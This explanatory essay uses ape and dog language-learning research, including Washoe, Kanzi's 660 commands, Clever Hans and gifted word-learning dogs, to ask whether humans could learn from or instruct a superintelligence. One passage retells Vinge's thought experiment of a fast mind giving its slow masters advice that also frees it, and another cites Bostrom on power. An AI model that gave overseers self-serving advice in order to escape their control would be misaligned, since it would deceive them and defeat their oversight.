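# Can humans understand or teach a far more intelligent mind? What the gaps between species show

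## What is being asked, and why other species are brought in

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined "superintelligence" in much the same way. People who take the possibility seriously want to know whether humans could talk with such a mind, learn from it, or tell it what to do. Nobody can test this yet, so they look at the existing gaps between species and ask what a person can communicate to an ape, a dog or a rat.

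No existing system fits the description, though some outdo the best people at particular tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that thousands of its AI agents had together produced a formal proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had long been unable to answer (recounted in Rafizadeh, *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*). People are still better at open-ended work that calls for judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new evaluations, its researchers found none of them useful, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

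### The argument from the dog

In conversation, people usually make the argument in one sentence: we cannot teach a dog algebra, so a mind as far above us as we are above dogs could not make itself understood to us.

In *The AI Revolution*, the blogger Tim Urban (2015) writes that a chimpanzee can get used to humans and skyscrapers but will never grasp that humans built the skyscrapers. He then draws intelligence as a staircase and places a machine two steps above us, which he takes to be as far as we are above chimpanzees. He says we could not understand what that machine does even if it tried to explain. For a machine much higher up, he compares us to ants and supposes that the machine "could try for years to teach us" and get nowhere. Wanderings' *Neil deGrasse a fascinatingly disturbing thought* retells a similar comparison by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who notes that about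 one percent of DNA separates humans from chimpanzees and asks us to imagine a life form one percent beyond us.

Written out in full, the argument needs more steps than the one-sentence form lets on:

1. Humans cannot teach a dog algebra, however long and however well they try.
2. What defeats them is the cognitive gap, meaning the difference between what the two minds can represent, learn or reason about.
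3. A superintelligence would stand at least as far above humans as humans stand above dogs.
4. A gap of that size has the same effect whichever two minds lie on either side of it.
5. Therefore a superintelligence could not teach humans what it knows, or make itself understood to them.

The first premise describes a failure that few people would dispute. The second is an explanation of that failure, which can be wrong even though the failure is real. The third is a prediction about how far a superintelligence would exceed us, and it assumes that dogs, people and machines can be placed on one scale. The fourth, which people usually leave unstated, is a general claim about minds that is needed to apply what we have learned about dogs to anything else.

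Animal comparisons are also used to make points about AI that don't concern whether we could understand it. In a 2015 radio interview, Bostrom pointed out that the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do, which is a point about power. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* disputes this comparison. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said he could picture a time when humans would be to robots what dogs are to humans, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* interprets this as a remark about companionship. Either man could be right about the future even if a superintelligence could explain itself to us perfectly well.

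### Three questions that run together

"Communicating with a superintelligence" raises at least three questions, and each has a different parallel in a person's life with a dog.

| Question | Who does the teaching | Nearest case with a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Could humans learn from a superintelligence? | The superintelligence | A person trains a dog |
| Could humans teach or instruct a superintelligence? | Humans | A dog gets its owner to notice or do something |
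| Would a superintelligence understand humans? | Possibly nobody | A person works out what a dog wants or fears |

The argument about algebra covers only whether humans could learn, so the claim that humans could never teach a far more intelligent machine needs its own evidence.

Most of what people know about cross-species teaching comes from training, and nearly all training is teaching downward, in which the more capable side teaches the less capable one. The long projects with apes, dogs and rats ran in that direction. If a superintelligence taught humans, humans would be in the animal's position, so we may be able to infer something about what they would fail to learn from what a dog fails to learn from its trainer. Such failures bear only indirectly on teaching upward, in which the less capable side teaches the more capable one, because the student is then the better learner.

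Animal trainers also have advantages unrelated to how well they explain things. The Free Press' *You Are No Longer the Smartest Type of Thing on Earth* notes that people generally keep pets smaller and weaker than themselves, which lets them train the animals and restrain them if necessary. Some of the success of animal training comes from this physical control and from control over treats, and a human who tried to instruct a superintelligence might have much less of both.

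Whether a superintelligence could understand humans is a separate question. A vet can learn a great deal about a sick dog without teaching it anything and without the dog trying to explain. Similarly, a superintelligence might understand humans thoroughly while they understood almost nothing of it. But skill at hard problems does not guarantee that it would understand them. The blogger thezvi complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (released in autumn 2026), that the model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

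### What counts as teaching

Biologists needed a definition of teaching before they could ask whether animals do it. *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?* (Caro and Hauser, 1992) provides the one many of them use. National Wildlife Federation's *Do Animals Teach?* explains its three conditions in plain words: the teacher changes its behavior in the presence of an inexperienced pupil, the change puts the teacher at some disadvantage, and as a result the pupil gains knowledge or a skill faster or earlier in life than it would have alone.

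Caro and Hauser argued that an animal can teach without tracking what its pupil knows or understanding that the pupil has a mind, because natural selection could still favor helpful guidance. They sorted the reported cases into "opportunity teaching", where adults give the young a chance to practice, and "coaching", where adults encourage or punish what the young do.

Meerkats are one of the best-documented cases of opportunity teaching. These small African mongooses eat scorpions, which are dangerous to a beginner. *Teaching in Wild Meerkats* (Thornton and McAuliffe, 2006) combined observation with experiments in the wild. The University of Cambridge's *Wild meerkats school their young* describes how adults at first kill or disable the prey they bring to pups, often by removing a scorpion's sting, and hand over more live prey as the pups grow. The adults judge the pups' age by their calls.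 Sohn's *Feeding School for Meerkats* reports that when the researchers played recordings of older pups, the adults left more of the prey alive. The adults therefore cannot have relied only on watching how well a pup handled its food.

The pups learned from the practice. For three days the researchers gave one group live scorpions without stings and another group hard-boiled eggs. Afterwards every pup in the scorpion group could catch and kill a live scorpion, while only a third of the egg-fed pups could grab one.

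The definition has critics. National Geographic's *Are we the teachable species?* gives the example of a father who shows his son how to make a bow. The demonstration may add a minute or two to the job, which is hardly a cost, yet the father is plainly teaching. The 2015 review *How to learn about teaching* reports wide disagreement over how to define the word. The cost condition fits machines especially badly, because a superintelligence might explain something to a human at almost no cost to itself, and we would still call that teaching. The other two conditions carry over well enough, and neither requires the teacher and the pupil to belong to the same species.

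Training overlaps with teaching, but successful training proves only that behavior changed. A trainer shapes what an animal does by controlling the consequences. This can meet all three of Caro and Hauser's conditions, and it looks much like what they call coaching. Suppose an owner has used biscuits to train a dog to bark four times at a card that reads "2 + 2". To credit the dog with addition, we would want to see it bark correctly at sums it had never seen. The argument about algebra concerns understanding like this, which the pupil can apply to new cases.

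Teaching across species requires some communication, but two animals can communicate a great deal without either teaching the other. When a dog scratches at the door, for example, it tells its owner something, but the owner may gain no new skill or lasting knowledge.

Two minds can also relate to each other through care, trust or habit, with hardly any teaching. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, has suggested that engineers build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it values people as a mother values a far less capable child. If that worked, it would settle how the AI treats us, but not whether we could follow its reasoning.

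### Four ways a lesson can fail

According to the argument, the trainer fails because of the gap between the minds. That is one of at least four causes of failure, and they call for different remedies.

Teaching fails because of a representational limit when the learner cannot form the idea at all. If Urban is right, his chimpanzee is an example, because it can see the tower and the humans, but no demonstration will ever teach it that the humans built the tower.

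A channel limit means that the two sides have no signal that can carry the lesson. Dolphins cannot pronounce English words or write them down, whatever they may be able to think. The marine mammal scientist Diana Reiss has used new technology to work on this obstacle, and StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries* shows a dolphin named Foster using a touch screen to communicate. Such a device can remove a channel limit without changing the dolphin's mind.

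Teaching sometimes fails because the teacher lacks the knowledge or cannot put it in a form the learner can use. Native speakers have this problem when a foreigner asks why one word order sounds right and another sounds wrong, because they have used the rule all their lives but cannot state it. A human teaching an animal may have even more difficulty, with little idea of how the lesson looks or smells to the animal.

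Some learners could grasp the lesson but have no reason to attend to it or act on it, which is a motivational limit. For example, a boy who knows ten seasons of football results by heart may fail a test on thirty French verbs even though his memory is fine.

These failures can look identical from the outside, because in each case the pupil does not do what the teacher hoped. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one thing at a time, such as the signal, the teacher or the size of the reward. If the pupil then succeeds, the earlier failure was not an inability to form the idea. If the pupil still fails after every such change, a representational limit becomes more likely, though researchers may have overlooked a method that would have worked. A pupil can also have more than one limit at once. The argument from the dog depends on a representational limit, because only that kind of failure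 would persist however good the teacher was.

### What "smarter" might mean

One mind can exceed another in more than one way, and the prospects for teaching depend on which. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarize. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and does best at tasks that can be broken into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it is not necessarily faster or better at what humans already do.

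Speed alone poses no obvious problem of understanding. A mind that thinks human thoughts a million times faster could write them down, and people could read them at their own pace, although they would soon fall far behind. Something similar holds for a collective. No one person knows how to build every part of an airliner, but each engineer can explain her own part to a patient listener. The comparison with animals applies to quality. Bostrom explains quality by the difference between humans and other animals, and also by the difference between people who have a certain mental capacity and people who lack it. The forms may not stay separate for long, since he holds that each could eventually bring about the others. A fast enough mind, for example, might design a better one.

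The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar distinction two decades earlier in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a sped-up human-level mind "weak superhumanity". He imagined a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the prisoner would in time come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. In this example, the fast mind is dangerous because it can easily get its advice across to the slow ones.

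Vinge wrote that "strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster human mind. He admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, so he offered a thought experiment. Suppose a dog's mind ran so fast that it got through centuries of experience in a short time. He asked whether all that "doggy living" would ever add up to a human insight. He clearly expects the answer to be no, and Urban says the same of a chimpanzee whose brain runs thousands of times faster. Nobody has tried it. If the intuition is right, the gap between dogs and people is one of quality, and more time would not close it. A superintelligence would not necessarily differ from people in the same way. Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up, which would close the gap by changing the dog rather than what it is taught.

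A few years later, in a mailing list post titled *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's would. He remarked that any person of normal intelligence, given enough scrap paper, could act as a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any program. It is hard to imagine a dog doing that at any speed. Given enough time, a person could therefore work through every step of a superintelligence's calculation by hand and still have no idea what the calculation was about.

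## Apes taught signs and symbols

Researchers have tried to teach apes human language since the early twentieth century. When one method stalled, someone usually tried another, so the results help show whether a lesson failed because of the ape, the signal or the teacher.

### From speech to signs

The first teachers used speech. In the early 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee who came to understand about 100 words but never tried to say them, according to Premack and Premack in *Teaching Language to an Ape*. In the 1940s Keith and Cathy Hayes took in a chimpanzee called Viki. *Great ape language* credits her with four spoken words ("mama", "papa", "cup" and "up") after nearly seven years of intensive exposure to English.

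The psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner thought chimpanzees might be unable to speak because they couldn't control their lips and tongue, not because they lacked the intelligence for language. Writing in National Geographic (1978), the teacher of the gorilla Koko called this idea the Gardners' breakthrough. They had watched film of Viki and noticed that they could follow her with the sound off, because she gestured while she tried to pronounce words. Apes have much better control of their hands than of their mouths. A gorilla seems unable to form the "W" of American Sign Language, but *Language Instruction in the Laboratory* treats this as a minor handicap and says apes are physically well able to sign.

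In 1966 the Gardners began raising Washoe, a chimpanzee about ten months old, like a human child, and taught her to sign. *Animal & Human Language* reports that she had some 130 signs after about four years. *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees* (Beran and Heimbauer, 2015) puts her score for naming objects in photographs at about 80 percent. Viki and Washoe were both chimpanzees raised by humans, so the jump from four spoken words to more than a hundred signs suggests that a channel limit had held Viki back.

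Washoe also strung signs together. *R. Allen Gardner, 91, Dies* in The New York Times reports that she signed "water birds" when she saw a pair of swans. If she meant birds that live on water, she had combined two meanings into a new one, which linguists call compositionality. Researchers have since looked for it in the calls of wild bonobos. Zimmer (2025) illustrates it with the phrase "bad dancer", which means someone who dances badly, not a bad person who also dances. But Washoe had both water and birds in front of her, so she may have named one and then the other. We can't tell which she did from a single sighting.

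David and Ann James Premack taught a chimpanzee called Sarah to use about 130 pieces of plastic as words, so she did not have to form signs with her hands. Schoenemann (2022), in *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes*, recounts that when they asked her what color an apple is, she chose the token for "red", although her token for "apple" was blue. She must have been thinking of the fruit, not the token. She also responded correctly to "Sarah insert apple pail banana dish", putting the apple in the pail and the banana in the dish, even though "pail" was right next to "banana". Schoenemann adds that the reports don't make clear how many sentences of this type she got right, so nobody can tell whether she did better than chance.

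### Nim and Clever Hans

The psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a young chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky to find out whether an ape could make a sentence. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), Terrace, Petitto and colleagues analyzed more than 19,000 of Nim's strings of signs. At first they found what looked like grammar, because certain signs, such as "more", tended to come in a particular position in two-sign strings. Neither memorized phrases nor simple position habits could explain this pattern.

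Terrace and his colleagues changed their minds after studying the videotapes. Nim mostly signed after his teacher's signs had prompted him, and he interrupted his teachers far more than a child interrupts adults. Films of other signing apes showed a similar pattern. Nim had seemed better at language in the written records because they listed his signs but left out what his teachers signed. Some of the students who looked after him objected to the way Terrace ran the project, so limits in the teaching may explain part of the failure.

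A teacher can also give an answer away without signing anything. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse known as Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied who asked the questions and what the horse could see. Hans did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly moved their heads slightly when Hans reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw this.

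Blind testing guards against such cues by ensuring that nobody the animal can see knows the right answer. Beran and Heimbauer tested chimpanzees who had learned lexigrams, abstract symbols that each stand for a word. A photograph appeared on a screen, and the chimpanzee used a joystick to choose among four lexigrams while the experimenter stayed where he couldn't see the screen. They repeated the tests every year for ten years. The chimpanzees retained different numbers of words, including words for things they rarely asked for.

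Terrace later argued in *Why Chimpanzees Can’t Learn Language* (Columbia University Press) that chimpanzees have a more basic problem than grammar: "They can't even learn words." He argues that infants name things, while chimpanzees only demand rewards. The chimpanzees in the ten-year study did get food for most of their correct answers, but they could link a symbol to its object without help and remember the link for years. Whether this counts as knowing a word depends on whether knowing a word also requires using it to tell someone about the world.

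### Kanzi's 660 commands

The primatologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues changed how apes learned symbols. An earlier chimpanzee, Lana, had earned rewards for correctly arranging symbols called lexigrams on a computerized keyboard. Kanzi, a bonobo born in 1980, learned by immersion, without formal conditioning. The people around him spoke English and used lexigrams as they talked to him, and he learned the symbols by using them with his caregivers. His board eventually held 395 lexigrams, according to *Bo-NO-bouba-kiki*.

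Panzee, a chimpanzee who heard and responded to speech from the age of eight days, also came to understand spoken English, but Sherman, a chimpanzee who started formal training at about two and a half, never did. Some of chimpanzees' apparent limits were therefore probably limits of the teaching. Beran and Heimbauer point out that these animals also differed in starting age and in whom they lived with, so it is unclear how much the method itself contributed. *Degraded and computer-generated speech processing in a bonobo* reports that Kanzi could recognize even words that researchers had distorted or generated by computer, so the apes' hearing was evidently good enough for speech.

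Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues published the main test of Kanzi's English in 1993. They gave him 660 spoken commands, many of them deliberately odd, such as "put the pine needles in the refrigerator", so that he couldn't rely on routine. The speaker sat in front of him for the first 244 commands and behind a one-way mirror for the other 416. Some commands involved other people in the room, such as telling Kanzi to chase or tickle them. After command 344, these people wore headphones playing loud music so that they couldn't hear the commands.

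Most of the commands are weak tests of grammar. An animal that knows "put", "pine needles" and "refrigerator" can guess the rest, because only one sensible action fits. The linguist Robert Truswell discusses this strategy as "semantic soup". The course notes *Origins and Evolution of Language* explain that the listener combines the meanings of the words in whatever way fits best and ignores the grammar.

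Twenty pairs of commands were much harder to solve this way, because reversing the order of the objects or people changed the action. One pair was "Pour the Coke in the lemonade" and "Pour the lemonade in the Coke." A listener who knows the words but guesses at the order will get each sentence right half the time. One who always does whatever seems more natural will get only one sentence in each pair right. To get both right consistently, a listener has to use the order.

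The researchers scored 31 of these 40 sentences as correct, 7 as partly correct and 2 as incorrect. One success was inventive. When they asked Kanzi to put some water on the carrot, he threw the carrot outdoors, where it was raining heavily. (That trial wasn't blind.)

The psychologist Clive Wynne called the scoring "unreasonably generous". When the experimenter asked Kanzi to pour the juice in the egg, he sniffed and shook the bowl with the egg in it, and poured only after the experimenter had repeated and reworded the request. When he heard "Kanzi is going to chase Liz", he stayed seated. After hearing it again, he tapped Liz on the leg and she chased him. Both responses counted as correct. Wynne said Kanzi got only 57 percent right even on the official scoring, and less than 30 percent on a stricter one.

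Schoenemann checked the published transcripts. In the egg trial, Kanzi had picked up a can opener and tried to use it on the juice can, which makes sense if he meant to pour the juice. Kanzi never tried to pour the egg. Schoenemann concedes that nobody can tell what Kanzi understood about chasing Liz, but argues that in most of Wynne's other examples, Kanzi either did as he was told or made a mistake unrelated to word order.

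He also disputes that 57 percent is barely better than guessing. The figure seems to be a count of pairs, since on the original scoring Kanzi got both sentences fully right in 12 of the 20. Someone guessing would get both right in only a quarter of pairs. The table compares guessing with Kanzi's results, first as Schoenemann scores them and then with all of Wynne's objections accepted.

| Result for a pair | Expected from guessing | Schoenemann's scoring | With Wynne's objections accepted |
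|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences right | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| One right, one wrong | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 1 | 1 |

To find out how often chance would produce such results, Schoenemann simulated two coin tosses for each of 20 pairs and repeated this a million times. Fewer than one run in 100,000 had both tosses right in at least 14 pairs and one right in at least 5 others.

This way of counting understates the chance that a guesser would match Kanzi, because it leaves out some runs of coin flips that beat his result, such as one with 17 pairs fully right and 3 half right. Counting sentences is fairer. On Schoenemann's scoring, Kanzi got 33 of 40, which a guesser would match or beat about once in 47,000 attempts. If we accept Wynne's objections, he got 29, which a guesser would match or beat about once in 300 attempts. If we also drop every pair in which somebody might have cued him,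 he got 21 of 32, which a guesser would match or beat about once in 18 attempts.

Schoenemann did the rescoring himself, and some of his judgments are debatable. But guessing is a plausible explanation only if one sides with Wynne on every disputed trial and also discards part of the data, so Kanzi very probably understood that word order matters.

### "The oil and the tomato"

English speakers also group words into phrases, and phrases can contain other phrases. In "Fetch the oil and the tomato", "the oil" and "the tomato" combine into one phrase that names everything the listener should fetch. In *Order but no Structure in Bonobo English*, Truswell asked whether Kanzi could group words this way.

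Suppose he couldn't. When he hears "fetch", he needs one thing to fetch. Either the oil or the tomato would do, so the request has one noun too many. Planer (2023), in *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication*, describes what Truswell expected from such a listener. He should ignore the first object a third of the time, ignore the second a third of the time, and happen to bring both in the remaining third, which gives a predicted success rate of about 33 percent.

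Truswell found 26 requests of this kind among the 660 commands. He discarded 8, for example because Kanzi was already touching one of the objects. In the other 18, Kanzi ignored the first object 9 times and the second 5 times, and he did what the speaker wanted 4 times, or 22 percent of the time. Truswell estimated Kanzi's success rate for all the commands at 71.5 percent. At that rate, Kanzi would have fulfilled about 13 of the 18.

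The sample is small, and the prediction of exactly one third depends on an assumption about how often a confused listener guesses correctly. But the drop from his usual rate is too large to be due to chance.

He may have forgotten one of the objects, since he left out the first one more often, as a forgetful listener might. However, the reversible sentences also named two things, and he usually dealt with both. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* reports that he could keep track of at least two hidden individuals at once. He may still have found it hard to carry out two errands from one request, or not worth the trouble.

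Truswell reports that Kanzi also did badly with function words, the small words that mark grammar. He says that joined nouns and function words are the only places in the 660 commands where a listener has to group words into phrases to get the meaning. Schoenemann thinks that even the reversible sentences involve a kind of hierarchy, because the Coke that Kanzi pours ranks above the lemonade that receives it. The two views are compatible, because Kanzi could know which noun plays which role and still be unable to fit two nouns into one role.

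Children are also slow to learn some of these structures, but they eventually do, and Kanzi never did. This is the best candidate for a representational limit in ape language research, but it isn't proven, because Truswell analyzed what Kanzi had picked up by himself, not what he could have learned from lessons on joined nouns.

### Imaginary juice

Near the end of Kanzi's life, Bastos and Krupenye tested whether he could follow a game of pretend (*Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, 2026). This requires a secondary representation, a thought about an imagined situation that is kept separate from what is really there. For example, a child at a pretend tea party treats her cup as full while knowing that it's empty.

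Kanzi first learned to point to the container that held real juice, and he got all 18 of these trials right. In the test, an experimenter placed two transparent, empty cups in front of him, pretended to fill both from an empty jug, then pretended to pour one cup back into the jug and asked, "Where's the juice?" Kanzi chose the cup that still held pretend juice in 34 of 50 trials, without being rewarded for his answers, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026). Random guessing would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time.

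He might have thought the cup really had juice in it. To check, the researchers offered him a cup of real juice and a cup they had only pretended to fill, and asked which he wanted. He chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials. They then repeated the first experiment with an imaginary grape and two jars, and he was right in 31 of 45 trials.

Daniel Povinelli, a biologist at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, says in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?* that Kanzi may just have recognized that the experimenter had left one cup untouched. The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez suggests something similar in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026). Kanzi had learned to point to cups with something in them. When he had to choose between two cups that looked empty, he may have picked the one nobody had turned over, in case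 it held something he couldn't see.

ScienceBlog's *The bonobo who can pretend* reports that the researchers considered whether the handling of the cups had drawn the bonobo's attention, but this would have led him to the wrong cup. He could still have chosen correctly by avoiding the cup that the experimenter had just pretended to empty. To test this explanation, the experimenter could pretend to empty both cups and then pretend to refill one, so that the right cup would also be the last one handled.

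Kanzi was wrong in about a third of the pretend trials. He scored about 99 percent on the rewarded trials with real food and drink that the researchers mixed in, so boredom or distraction is unlikely to explain his errors. Either he cared less when there was no reward, or he found imaginary juice much harder to keep track of than real juice.

Paul Harris, a psychologist at Harvard, told Live Science in *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that it would be "a big leap" to equate Kanzi's behavior with what two-year-olds do, because they routinely make up pretend actions themselves, such as drinking from an empty cup. The psychologist Michael Tomasello told Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Can apes play pretend?*, that to be convinced he would need to see Kanzi pretend to pour water himself. Bastos said on Science Friday that she wished they had been able to look into this, but Kanzi died in March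 2025.

*Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* retells an anecdote of the kind Harris and Tomasello have in mind, about Viki, the chimpanzee who learned four words. At 18 months she pulled an imaginary toy around by an imaginary rope and acted as if it had caught on the furniture. Nobody ran controls, so the evidence that apes invent pretense is only anecdotal, whereas a controlled experiment has tested whether they can follow it.

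### Apes compared with toddlers

Comparing apes with humans requires testing more than a few famous apes. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The chimpanzees did about as well as the children on tests about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. The children did much better on tests about dealing with people, such as copying a solution or using a hint about where a reward was. They got about three quarters of these right, and the apes got about a third.

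Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that young children have special skills for learning from others, rather than being better than apes at everything. If so, apes are weakest at the skills a pupil needs, and their failure to learn something from a human teacher would be poor evidence that they couldn't form the idea.

Critics question whether the comparison is fair, because the children had grown up in human families and were tested by a member of their own species. Hopkins, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, make a related criticism of comparisons with dogs, which are known for following a pointing finger. They found that chimpanzees could rival the scores reported for pet dogs, and argued that differences in upbringing and in the choice of animals had made apes look worse than they are.

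Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Povinelli proposed a deeper limit in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They accepted that animals notice relations, for example that two objects look alike. But they argued that animals lack higher-order relational thought, the ability to reason about how one relation resembles another regardless of what the things look like. For example, a key is to a lock as a can opener is to a can, because both tools open something, even though they look nothing alike. If apes can't think this way, no one can teach them by analogy, and much human teaching depends on analogies.

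Sarah is an apparent counterexample. In 1981 David Premack and two colleagues reported that she had solved analogies between household objects, including one with a lock and a can. Penn and his co-authors thought simpler strategies might explain her choices.

Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie agreed that humans far exceed other species at relational reasoning, but argued that we need a system of symbols, such as language, to use this ability. Some evidence from apes fits this view. Chimpanzees trained with symbols for "same" and "different" have learned to match one pair of identical objects with another identical pair, which chimpanzees without this training generally fail to do. Penn and his co-authors object that an animal could pass this test by noticing how uniform each pair looks. If Gentner and Christie are right, however, better symbols can extend what a pupil is able to represent.

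### Which limits stopped the apes

The Gardners got past the channel limit by switching to signs, and immersion seems to have removed part of the teacher's limit, but the apes still produced very short messages. *A Cross-Species Study of Gesture and Its Role in Symbolic Development* (Gillespie-Lynch, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) compared video of Panzee, the bonobo Panbanisha and a human girl. The girl was clearly combining words by 18 months, while the apes still used mainly single symbols at 26 months, although they had grown up surrounded by language. Kanzi did develop some order in his messages. He began with both "hide peanut" and "peanut hide" and later settled on putting the verb first, according to Linguistic Discovery's *Did Kanzi the bonobo understand language?*

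Limited motivation could explain much of this. Tomasello argues that apes, unlike one-year-old children, have no urge to share an experience for its own sake. A child holds up a toy just to show it to someone. An ape who only wants a banana has little use for grammar, because the symbol for "banana" is usually enough to get one. But apes may not lack the urge to share entirely, since Beran and Heimbauer say that Panzee sometimes commented on things and events around her.

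Lack of motive is a poorer explanation for Kanzi's trouble with "the oil and the tomato", because he was carrying out someone else's request both there and in the reversible sentences, where he did much better. A representational limit explains the difference more easily. It would be a narrow limit, though, since he could follow hundreds of unfamiliar commands but had trouble with "and".

Schoenemann points out that if one bonobo can learn English word order, then it is possible for bonobos. One bonobo's failure shows much less, because another might have succeeded. Kanzi became famous because he did so well, which makes him a poor guide to the average bonobo. The primatologist Miquel Llorente, in comments for Science Media Centre Spain, calls him a "genius" and says a human environment amplified his development.

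Studying a single ape also cannot separate talent from upbringing. Bastos and Krupenye claim only that pretense is within the reach of "at least, an enculturated ape", meaning one raised in close contact with human culture. Kanzi's training with symbols may have allowed him to show researchers an ability that all bonobos have, or it may have given him that ability. To find out, researchers would need to run the same tests on bonobos without his training, but those bonobos would have no easy way to understand the question "Where's the juice?"

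## Dogs taught words

Talent and upbringing are easier to tell apart in dogs than in a single ape like Kanzi, because millions of dogs grow up in human homes and hear people talk.

### Commands and names

Most dogs learn to sit when told, but very few learn what things are called. In WBHM's *These dogs can learn new words just by eavesdropping*, the cognitive scientist Shany Dror explains that a dog can learn that "fetch" means bringing something, but usually can't learn the difference between "fetch the ball" and "fetch the frisbee".

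*Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)* (Kőszegi, Fugazza and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier experiment in which dogs trained for four months learned commands for actions but not names for objects. These dogs could tell spoken words apart, so hearing wasn't the problem. One possible reason is that dogs tend to treat information as about places, not things. A dog that hears "ball" and finds the ball by the sofa may learn to go to the sofa.

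### Three months of practice

In *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model* (2021), Fugazza, Dror and colleagues tested whether practice would help dogs learn words. They recruited 47 family dogs that liked fetching toys. Thirteen owners gave up before the first test, which left 19 adult dogs and 15 puppies.

For three months the owners held several play sessions a day, each lasting five to ten minutes. They showed the dog a toy, repeated its name, played tug of war with it and threw it. A trainer coached every owner once a week. The dogs had to learn only two names to begin with. Each month the owner asked the dog 12 times to fetch one of the two toys, which lay where the owner couldn't see them, and this ruled out the kind of accidental cue that had helped Clever Hans.

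A dog choosing at random would be right half the time. After the first month the group averaged 54 percent, and the puppies did no better than the adults. The exception was Oliva, an adult Border collie, who got all 12 right. She learned 10 names in her first month and 11 more in her second before she died.

The researchers spent two years finding six Border collies that already knew the names of some of their toys, then gave them the same training. All six passed the two-toy test and went on to learn an average of about seven new names a month.

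Seven of the 40 dogs learned names quickly, while the other 33 showed very little sign of learning any. Fugazza and her colleagues had expected the ability to vary smoothly, with some dogs learning two or three names and a few learning more. They concluded that the seven differed from the rest in kind, and called them "gifted word learners". They compared the gift to absolute pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it, which most musicians never acquire however much they practice.

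They considered other explanations. The 33 dogs were motivated, since they eagerly brought back a toy every time, though not reliably the right one. Earlier practice with names wasn't essential, because Oliva had had none. The owners' skill didn't explain the result either, since at least ten owners of ordinary dogs were trainers or dog experts, compared with one owner among the six.

However, part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the dogs. They picked the six dogs for already knowing many names, which ruled out dogs of average ability. Oliva wasn't a typical recruit either. Her owner had asked to join because she thought Oliva listened to speech unusually closely.

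Kőszegi and her colleagues tested 20 pet dogs that might fall in between. Each knew about five names, according to their owners. As a group, the dogs chose the right one of two objects more often than chance, even when a panel hid the objects from the owner. Only one dog did so reliably when scored individually. But with at most 24 trials per dog, a dog that was right 60 percent of the time would score clearly above chance in only about one test in five. Ordinary dogs may therefore form weak links between words and objects. If so, gifted dogs may have much more of an ability that other dogs also have, though the difference in what they learn is still enormous.

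### Rico and Chaser

Rico, a Border collie, was the first of these dogs to become famous. His owners said he knew the names of more than 200 things. The psychologist Juliane Kaminski and two colleagues tested him in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog* (2004). He fetched 37 of 40 items correctly from a room where he couldn't see anyone.

They then put a new toy among seven familiar ones and asked for it by a name Rico had never heard. He brought the new toy in 7 of 10 sessions, apparently reasoning that the strange word couldn't belong to a toy whose name he knew, which is called choice by exclusion. Four weeks later, he picked out three of six toys introduced this way from among familiar toys and completely new ones. Kaminski and her colleagues took this as evidence of "fast mapping", a child's ability to guess what a word means after hearing it once.

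But Rico might have picked the new toy because it was new. Four weeks later, he might have remembered it as the toy that had recently earned him a reward. To rule out these explanations, a dog has to choose between two toys that are equally new and have both earned a reward. Fugazza, Andics and colleagues ran this test with a Border collie called Whisky in *Rapid learning of object names in dogs* (2021). She chose the new toy by exclusion 40 times out of 40. Then, when she had to tell two such toys apart by name, she got only 8 of 20 right.

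Whisky did much better when her owner played with her and named each new toy four times. She then got 17 of 24 right, and a Yorkshire terrier called Vicky Nina got 15 of 20. The dogs tended to forget the names after ten minutes to an hour. The play sessions were also shorter and probably less demanding than the exclusion task, which may also have helped. Still, Whisky's perfect score on the exclusion task shows that a dog can solve it without learning the new word, as young children often do.

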